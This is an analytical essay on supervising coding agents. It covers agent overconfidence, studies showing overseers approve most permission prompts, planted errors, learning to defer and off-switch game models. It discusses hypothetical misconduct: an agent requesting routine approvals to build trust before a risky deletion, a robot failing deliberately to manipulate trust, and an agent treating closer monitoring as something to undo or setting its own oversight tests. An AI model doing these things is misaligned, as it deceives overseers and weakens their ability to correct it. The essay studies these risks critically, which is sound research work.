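Coding agents often overestimate themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to review finished patches and estimate the chance that each patch solved its task. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Newer models have since replaced these, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) also finds that agents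 overestimate their results on average, though by less when they have more information.

Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee the right action either. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave agents impossible tasks, such as ones with a missing prerequisite. The agents recognised the obstacle 84.4% of the time, but they recognised it, acted appropriately and held to their judgement when challenged only 40.6% of the time.

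The planner also assumes that the robot and the person want the same thing. If a coding agent cares more about finishing the clean-up than its overseer does, it has a reason to build trust that the overseer would not endorse, as the robot in the plates example did. It could request the forty routine approvals first and leave the deletion until the overseer was used to saying yes. Each request would be genuine, and the overseer would see nothing wrong. The successes would be real evidence, but the agent would have chosen which evidence the overseer saw before the risky decision, and none of it would concern deletions.

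### The case for allowing some influence

Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, whereas their table-clearing robot could communicate only through its actions. This defence of the robot does not apply to a coding agent, which can write that it has not confirmed the duplicates. But language also gives an agent more ways to mislead, including the denials that worked so well after failed deliveries.

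Lowering someone's trust can also protect them. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, recommend "dampening" excess trust, for example with a timely warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. This seems safer than raising trust, because an overseer who trusts an agent less will usually check it more. But lowering trust is not always acceptable. Guo and colleagues' robot lowered trust to gain control, and an agent that gave needless warnings would teach its overseer to ignore them. A warning is acceptable if it is true and helps the person decide.

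Webb and Hunt also suggest that a robot could try to repair trust when it sees signs that trust is falling, such as closer monitoring or more manual overrides. That makes sense in a search-and-rescue team that cannot work together without trust. But an overseer who watches a coding agent more closely after a mistake may be right to do so, and an agent that treated the extra scrutiny as a problem to fix would be undermining a check on its own behaviour.

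An agent also cannot avoid all influence, because its performance changes trust even when it doesn't intend this. A ban on all influence would therefore prevent it from doing its work. The objection to deliberate failure is narrower, because the robot does a task badly only to change what the person believes. It would carry the bottles properly if doing so didn't affect anyone's trust. The same objection applies to an agent that delays a deletion only so that trust can build up first.

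### Stating capability honestly

One remedy is to reward a robot for giving people an accurate picture of what it can do. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, do this with the TICC-POMDP, short for Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP. Its hidden state includes the person's goal, the person's abilities and what the person believes about the robot's abilities. At each step the robot earns a bonus for the overlap between that belief, *p*, and the robot's true capability, *q*:

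overlap = Σᵢ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, here success and failure. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the person expects 95%, the overlap is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. If the person expects 65%, the overlap is also 0.85 (0.65 + 0.20). The overlap reaches its maximum of 1 only when the person expects 80%, so the bonus gives the robot no reason to inflate trust.

The planner can still fail on purpose to teach the person something, but the researchers replaced real failures with gestures. In their experiment, each person worked with a robot to collect items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and it showed this by hovering above them.

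The researchers analysed data from 24 of the 28 participants. In the last three of five rounds, those who worked with the TICC-POMDP robot earned significantly more than those who worked with a standard planner. They also reported more trust, and their beliefs about the robot's abilities became more accurate. The standard planner had neither the bonus nor any model of ability, so the experiment cannot show how much the bonus itself helped.

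The calculation also needs the robot's true capability. If an agent overestimates itself, the bonus will reward it for persuading the overseer to overestimate it too. The capability figures should therefore come from a source other than the agent's own estimate.

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes taking these cues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt. Gu's method sorts the prompts into 30 types of task and calculates how often each model wins at each type. It treats a high rate of ties as a sign of risk, which can trigger a clarifying question or an audit by a second model. The user sees these figures and can correct the system if it has misjudged the type of task.

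However, a win rate records which answer people preferred, not whether the work was correct. A model could win most comparisons about databases and still delete rows that someone needs. Gu acknowledges that high scores may encourage people to rely on a model too much. The tests showed that the task types help predict which model wins and how difficult a prompt is. They did not show that people who see the figures delegate more wisely. Success rates from a company's own records of the agent's deletions would be a better guide.

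Records can also correct an agent's average overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit its actual results, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling does not help the model tell good patches from bad ones. In its original reviews, the model rated a successful patch above a failed one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An honest agent could therefore report how often it succeeds at this kind of work, but might have little idea whether this deletion is safe.

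### Estimating trust without a reason to change it

A different remedy removes the agent's motive for influencing trust. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. Their examples include people's political beliefs and preferences. An overseer's trust also fits the definition, since the right level depends on the agent's capability, which nobody knows exactly.

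An agent's action can earn reward by two paths, through the work it does and through its effect on trust. An ordinary planner counts both. A path-specific objective counts only the first:

choose *a* to maximize E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))]

Here *U* is the total reward, and *Z*(*ā*) is how trust would develop if the agent took a default action *ā* instead of *a*. The agent can still use its estimate of trust to predict what the overseer will do. But its choice of *a* no longer affects the level of trust in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing the overseer's trust. The table-clearing robot would lose 0.3 points by failing with a bottle, and the calculated chance that the overseer will intervene on the glass would stay the same.

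Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round and collects 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

That last detail limits the method's usefulness for oversight. A coding agent with a path-specific objective would not make routine requests just to build trust, but it could still take advantage of trust that had risen for other reasons, as the grocery robot did with supervisors who trusted it.

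The table-clearing robot's behaviour also depends on the default. If the designer assumes that trust would stay at its present level, the robot has no reason to leave the glass until last, and it loses the reward it gained by doing so. If the default is a series of ordinary successes, trust rises in the calculation whatever the robot does, so the robot again has a reason to wait.

The method is also safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that ordinary actions are unlikely to change it for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated users of a service that recommends articles. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and accuracy fell only slightly. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Trust is probably unstable in the same way, since an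 AI's success at routine work can make an overseer more willing to trust it with deletions. Removing the AI's motive to influence trust does not remove this side effect, so the overseer still needs accurate figures for each kind of task.

Beyond a single step, a designer cannot separate the two paths by experiment alone, and also needs a simulation or further assumptions about how trust would have developed. Either one requires already having a good model of the overseer's trust.

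### Limits on what the agent may do

The simplest way to prevent deliberate failure is to leave it out of the AI's available actions. Without that option, Chen and colleagues' unreliable robot reached for the glass first, when the person was most likely to stop it. It used the person's caution without giving them false evidence.

However, a list of forbidden actions would not prevent trust-building, because moving a bottle and installing a package are both legitimate. The limit has to cover when the agent may act alone. Webb and Hunt recommend that people set the terms before a mission, including what the robot may do, when it must report uncertainty and what should reduce its autonomy. Under their scheme, an unreliable drone flying near civilians would hand back control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could continue alone.

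They also distinguish the trust people have from the trust a task requires. When people have less trust than the task requires, a team can lower the requirement by giving a person more control. A coding agent could similarly propose moving the rows to an archive, which requires less trust than deleting them because the overseer can reverse a mistake.

Webb and Hunt expect that some decisions will require more trust than a robot can or should obtain, and they leave those to people. A rule that sends every deletion from a live database to a person works this way. It doesn't depend on an estimate of trust, so the agent cannot loosen it by becoming more trusted. But somebody has to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the person will read the request.

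## What approvals and interruptions reveal about an overseer

Sending every deletion to a person protects the database only if that person examines the request. The agent has to judge whether they do from their approvals, rejections, interruptions and response times. The table-clearing and armour-advice planners both inferred trust from what people did. Several 2026 studies of people supervising coding agents make it possible to check that inference.

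### Several explanations for one click

An overseer who approves a request is complying with it, which is one form of reliance. Turning on automatic approval is also reliance on the agent, but it isn't compliance, because the overseer no longer receives requests.

Psychologists have two terms for reliance with too little checking. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system so loosely that its failures go unnoticed. *Automation bias* is letting the system's output replace one's own search for information. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They report that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the system did not point out, and errors of commission, in which they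 follow its wrong advice. An overseer who never asks about a backup because the agent didn't mention one makes an error of omission. An overseer who approves the deletion when the row count on the screen is plainly too high makes an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both.

A coding agent's overseer usually has several tasks at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same person must use the agent for their own work, approve its steps, judge their accuracy and foresee their consequences. They argue that long use of AI also weakens the skills oversight requires. Their work is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

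However, a missed error does not prove that the overseer was complacent. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that such errors often come from more complex reasoning under uncertainty, which depends on the decision, the person's skills and the tool's design. An overseer might approve the deletion of customer records for at least four reasons, and the agent could respond differently to each.

| Why the overseer approves | What would help |
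|---|---|
| They trust the agent with deletions, and its record justifies that | Nothing; the approval is sound |
| They trust it with deletions because it installs packages well | Its record on deletions alone |
| They did not read the request | A different reviewer, or a question that a click cannot answer |
| They read it but could not tell what the command would do | A description of the command's effects |

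Unclear approval requests contribute to some incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt closely would not help.

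### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that measured attention more directly than approval counts can. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

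Of the 1,053 testers, 143 caught the command, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make its default blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to support that change, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the human figure would be worrying on its own.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and the difference may not be due to fatigue. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, or how many testers were in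 each group. Even random timing would not entirely remove the problem, because a dangerous command can appear late only in a session with many prompts.

The testers were also not working on their own code, and had nothing to lose if a command went wrong. By Lee and See's definition, trust plays little part in such a decision. A developer might read more carefully when the database belongs to their employer. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

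*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. Those who decided on each action separately approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). They therefore stopped about 60%, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped.

The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of harm, but the frequency of bad requests probably explains part of the difference in their results. When seven of 18 actions are bad, a participant soon learns that requests are worth reading. Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to working with a mostly reliable agent. If frequency matters this much, improving an agent will make its overseer worse at catching the mistakes that remain, much as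 Parasuraman's participants missed the failures of highly reliable automation.

### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The low rejection rate for permission prompts therefore doesn't mean that these users are generally unwilling to say no.

One possible cause of the gap is how much the reviewer can see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and *diffs* (the lines a change would add or remove) give reviewers the most information, whereas most approval prompts show a single-line raw command. Another is that plans leave more room for disagreement. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but few users have a preference about simple commands, such as one that lists a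 directory. Rejection rates would therefore differ even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

After approving a plan, an overseer may also regard the commands that follow as already approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. If so, a quick approval of the forty-first command might rest on a careful reading of the plan an hour earlier. That would be reasonable for a step the plan described, but a serious mistake for a deletion it never mentioned. An agent could distinguish these cases by checking whether the command was in the approved plan, without estimating the overseer's attention.

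The 97% figure also leaves out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. One click on "don't ask again" may account for hundreds of later actions, so it would be wrong to count each one as a separate sign of trust.

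### Attention varies with the request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

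In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, forty careless approvals of installations are weak evidence about how the overseer will treat a deletion. But people may overestimate their own care. Nearly half of these respondents said they read requests carefully, whereas fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous one. The two groups differ, so the gap does not measure how inaccurate self-reports are, but it is a reason not to rely on them.

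An overseer who reviews code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review the code that agents write and how they approve agents' actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A harmful command may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code carefully may not reveal it later.

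Developers who knew about the risks did not report checking more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and people who know about incidents may be franker about their habits. Still, an agent would have little support for assuming that a security-conscious engineer was reading its requests.

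Lee and See described functional specificity as a property of trust, but a model of the overseer's attention seems to need something similar. A planner with a single "attentive or not" variable would apply what it learned from package installations to deletions, and vice versa, and could be wrong in both cases.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

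A single trust number fits this pattern badly. The trust-POMDP and OPTIMo both generally treat an intervention as a sign of low trust. A planner built on either would raise its estimate of experienced users' trust because of their automatic approvals and lower it because of their interruptions. The estimate might end up somewhere in between, which would predict neither behaviour.

Anthropic suggests that people change their way of supervising. New users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not the whole story. Suppose the chance of an interruption depended only on whether automatic approval was on. To produce 5% when 20% of sessions are automatic and 9% when 40% are, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions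 and 21% in automatic ones:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

Such a large difference seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. Anthropic mentions harder tasks and a better sense of when to step in. The study compares users at different levels of experience, so people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up after ten.

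Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Someone who stops the agent because it has already solved their problem may trust it completely. OPTIMo allows for some interventions that don't come from distrust, but with a coding agent these could easily outnumber the ones that do.

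An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because a person who has left the room cannot interrupt. But the overseer may be attending to something other than safety. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An overseer who often redirects the agent could therefore still miss a destructive command.

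Separate variables for trust and attention would fit the February data better, since trust could rise while attention stayed high. The planner would also need to know how the overseer supervises. It can infer nothing from silence between prompts if the overseer approves each step, but if they have turned on automatic approval, silence could mean that they are watching and content or that they have stepped away.

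### What ten approvals are worth

Routine approvals reveal little about whether an overseer is paying attention, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical example, that attentive overseers approve 95% of harmless requests and inattentive ones approve 99%. Suppose also that attentive overseers approve 10% of clearly harmful requests and inattentive ones approve 95%. The table starts from even odds that the overseer is attentive and assumes that their attention does not change.

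| What the overseer does | Chance if attentive | Chance if inattentive | Probability of inattention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves ten harmless requests in a row | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Approves one harmful request | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Rejects one harmful request | 90% | 5% | 5% |

After ten routine approvals, the probability that the overseer is inattentive rises from 50% to 0.99¹⁰ ÷ (0.99¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) = 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.599) = 60%. Approving one harmful request would raise it from 50% to 90%, because inattentive overseers are 9.5 times as likely as attentive ones to approve such a request. It would take about 55 routine approvals to provide equally strong evidence. The agent learns most from the rare harmful requests, because attentive and inattentive overseers respond almost identically to routine ones.

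These rates are invented, and applying them to Anthropic's experiment shows why real ones would be hard to obtain. If 10% of the testers were attentive and 90% were not, the expected catch rate would be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%, close to the observed 13.6%. But the result would be the same if every tester glanced at every prompt and had a 13.6% chance of noticing something wrong. Escalating to a different person might reach an attentive one in the first case, but in the second any other reviewer would probably be just as unreliable. Showing each tester only one dangerous command cannot distinguish the two cases. Showing each tester several could, because if attention were concentrated in a few testers, those few would catch nearly all of theirs.

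The result also depends on how easy the harm is to recognise. Suppose the harmful command is opaque, like the setup script, and even attentive overseers approve it 70% of the time. One missed error then raises the probability of inattention only from 50% to 58%. An agent that used the figures for obvious errors would wrongly treat an overseer as inattentive when they had read the request but could not have recognised the harm.

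### Response times and requests for evidence

Response time is informative mainly when it is short. If a request contains forty words and the overseer reads four words a second, an approval after one second shows that they did not read it all. The approval may still be a good decision, since people recognise a familiar command at a glance. A slow reply is more ambiguous, because the overseer may have been reading the request, working on something else or away from the screen.

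In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe reviewers who replied more slowly but showed no sign of reading more closely. Over seven months, they followed 400 people who reviewed agents' *pull requests*, or proposed sets of code changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The extra hours were probably waiting time.

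Because this study follows the same people over time, it avoids the main weakness of the comparison between Anthropic's early and late testers. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and an approval gives a reviewer less to comment on than a rejection does. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but this too fits either habituation to agents or improvement in the agents. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out justified trust.

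Requests for evidence are more informative when they occur. Suppose an attentive overseer asks to see the matched rows 20% of the time and an inattentive one 1% of the time. A single request raises the probability that the overseer is attentive from 50% to 95%, while the absence of a request lowers it only to 45%. Software can also record whether the overseer opened a diff. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, or changes to databases and production settings, without close review. But those who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secret files without close review, so not every sign of diligence predicts closer review. Once overseers learned that opening a diff made the agent treat them as attentive, some would presumably open diffs without reading them.

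### Planting errors

Planted errors give the strongest evidence, since whoever plants one knows the right answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends them where natural errors are too rare to measure how often overseers catch them, and compares them with the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators face when they requalify. It also recommends scoring both false alarms and misses. An overseer who rejected 90% of requests without reading them would catch about 90% of planted errors.

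A standard measure that combines the two is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of harmful requests that the overseer rejects, *F* is the share of harmless ones, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The attentive overseer in the example rejects 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. The inattentive overseer has a d′ of about 0.7. Someone who rejects 90% of everything has a d′ of zero, because d′ measures how well people distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones rather than how often they reject requests.

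Each planted error takes up some of the overseer's time. An overseer who believes that the agent really proposed something dangerous will also trust it less, on false evidence, as with the robot that dropped bottles on purpose. Telling overseers in advance that some requests will be tests avoids most of the deception, but people who expect tests may read more closely than they otherwise would. The organisation may welcome that, although it then has to keep testing. The organisation or the software around the agent should set the tests, because an agent that set its own could choose ones that made its overseer look less reliable and so gain a reason to act alone. Approving a planted error must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text of the prompt changed.

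The information also goes out of date. If the overseer has a 10% chance of switching states between requests, as in the earlier example, a 90% probability of inattention falls to about 54% after ten requests, unless the overseer's answers provide more evidence. A planted error each morning would reveal very little about the overseer's attention that afternoon. Testing often enough to keep the estimate current would require more prompts, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking tired reviewers more often can make supervision less safe.

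## When deferring to a fallible overseer helps

An overseer who misses most mistakes can still be worth asking if the agent would do worse alone. Machine learning researchers call leaving a decision to someone else *deferring*. For a coding agent, this covers both asking and escalating.

### Comparing the agent with its overseer

The oldest rule dates from 1970, when Chow analysed programs that can refuse to classify an example. Mozannar and Sontag explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that this approach gives every refusal the same penalty, *c*. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* sure. For example, if the penalty for refusing is 0.1, an agent that is 80% sure the customer rows are duplicates should refuse to decide, because deciding alone has an expected penalty of 0.2.

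But somebody has to decide the cases that the program refuses, and that person also makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced the fixed cost with the person's own error on each case, and called the result *learning to defer*. The system minimizes

Σᵢ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) + *s*ᵢ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)]

For each case *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, *m*ᵢ is the model's and *h*ᵢ is the person's. The loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Madras and colleagues prove that this objective matches the older one when the person's loss is the same in every case, as it is when the person is always right.

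They give the example of a model that screens for skin cancer and is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. Under the older rule it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule when every error costs the same. The system should defer if

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

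The left side is the chance that the model's best answer *y* is correct, given what it can see, *x*. The right side is the chance that the expert's answer *M* is correct in the same situation. Suppose a coding agent has an 85% chance of judging correctly whether anyone still needs a dormant customer's record, and its overseer has a 97% chance. The agent has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether an opaque setup script is safe, and the overseer has a 55% chance. The agent should ask the overseer about the record but decide about the script itself, even though it is less certain about the script, and it may well decide not to run it.

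Counting every error equally is a poor fit for oversight. If 1% of a certain kind of command is harmful, an overseer who approves them all is right 99% of the time. An overseer who catches every harmful command but wrongly rejects 2% of the others is right about 98% of the time, so counting errors equally would rank the careless overseer higher. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows any weights for errors. If approving a harmful command has a weight of 100 and rejecting a harmless one has a weight of 1, the careless overseer's average loss per command is 1 and the careful one's is about 0.02.

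Mozannar and Sontag also show why training the model and the deferral rule together can help. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and fits neither well. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one. But a coding agent trained this way might never become good at the decisions it learned to hand over. If its overseer then stopped reading its requests, nobody would be making those decisions well.

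These methods need examples of the expert's past decisions and an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. Madras and colleagues had to simulate their decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain. Estimating an agent's reliability is also difficult. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict their success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, and the database agent is at that stage when it proposes the deletion.

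### The off-switch game

In learning to defer, the system has data on how often the expert is right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask why an AI would let a person overrule it. Their robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know the value to the human, *U*, of an action it is considering. It can act without consulting the human, for a payoff of *U*, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

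A rational human who knows *U* allows the action if it is beneficial and stops it otherwise, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. If the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even when the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

With a human who makes mistakes, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the average result of waiting, and the second is the result of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

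In the database case, suppose that deleting duplicates gains 1 point, deleting rows that someone needs loses 20, and asking for approval loses nothing. The table uses the hypothetical approval rates from earlier, in which attentive overseers approve 95% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, while inattentive overseers approve 99% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones.

| What the agent does | Average points if there is a 10% chance that someone needs the rows | If there is a 2% chance |
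|---|---|---|
| Acts | −1.10 | 0.58 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an overseer who is always right | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Asks an attentive overseer | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Asks an inattentive overseer | −1.01 | 0.59 |

At a 10% risk, asking scores 0.90 points more than stopping if the overseer is always right, and 0.66 more if the overseer is attentive but sometimes wrong. If the overseer is inattentive, asking scores about a point less than stopping. The agent should then stop or escalate, because acting without asking would be even worse.

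At a 2% risk, acting looks worthwhile, and asking an inattentive overseer adds only 0.01 points. Any penalty for asking above that amount would make acting alone the better choice. But if the agent has underestimated the risk and the true chance is 10%, acting alone will lose 1.1 points on average. An overseer's inattention is therefore a reason to act alone only if the agent's own estimate of the risk is reliable.

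Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that deferring to the human helps only if the human's decision depends on the action's value. If the human switched the robot off at random, the robot could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. An overseer who approves 97% of requests regardless of their content is equally uninformative.

### How human error shrinks the gain

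Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a *noisily rational* human, who usually chooses correctly but errs more often when little is at stake:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A β near 0 describes a rational human, and a very large β describes one who decides by tossing a coin. The trust-POMDP used the same kind of curve to predict interventions. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

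Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

The slope π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions are informative. The second term is the average loss there would be if the human overruled the robot just as often but at random.

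For example, suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. A rational human would stop it 31% of the time, and the gain from waiting would be 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40 points. If the human decides by coin toss, the first term is 0 and waiting loses 0.5 points. If the robot's standard deviation is only 0.5, even a rational human adds just 0.004 points, so a small amount of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the right action is clear to the car and the toddler's judgement is poor.

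The example is persuasive because the car actually knows what to do. A wrongly confident robot would reach the same conclusion about a competent adult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants does not solve this, because it makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

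Noisy rationality also poorly describes people who approve actions out of habit. In this model, the overseer allows a harmful action less than 50% of the time, whatever the value of β, and allows an action worth almost nothing only slightly more than half the time. Yet Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. A better model would include a general tendency to approve.

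Uncertainty remains central in later models that relax the assumptions about human error. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human with limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the inattentive overseer in the table shows.

Another limitation is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose. Before asking, a coding agent can usually learn more without doing harm or bypassing anyone, for example by checking whether any recent order refers to the doubtful rows.

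### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that an AI may do better by sometimes not asking the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and wants the same result as the AI.

Their main example is close to the database case. A person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

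| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and allowing it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then average 1 point. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises their average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 points, the best they can achieve without talking to each other.

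The AI acts alone here only when the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and it asks about the modern code, which could crash the computer. The doubtful rows resemble the modern code, so the example does not justify the database agent deleting them without asking. But this division depends on the payoffs Garber and colleagues chose, and the general model does not guarantee it.

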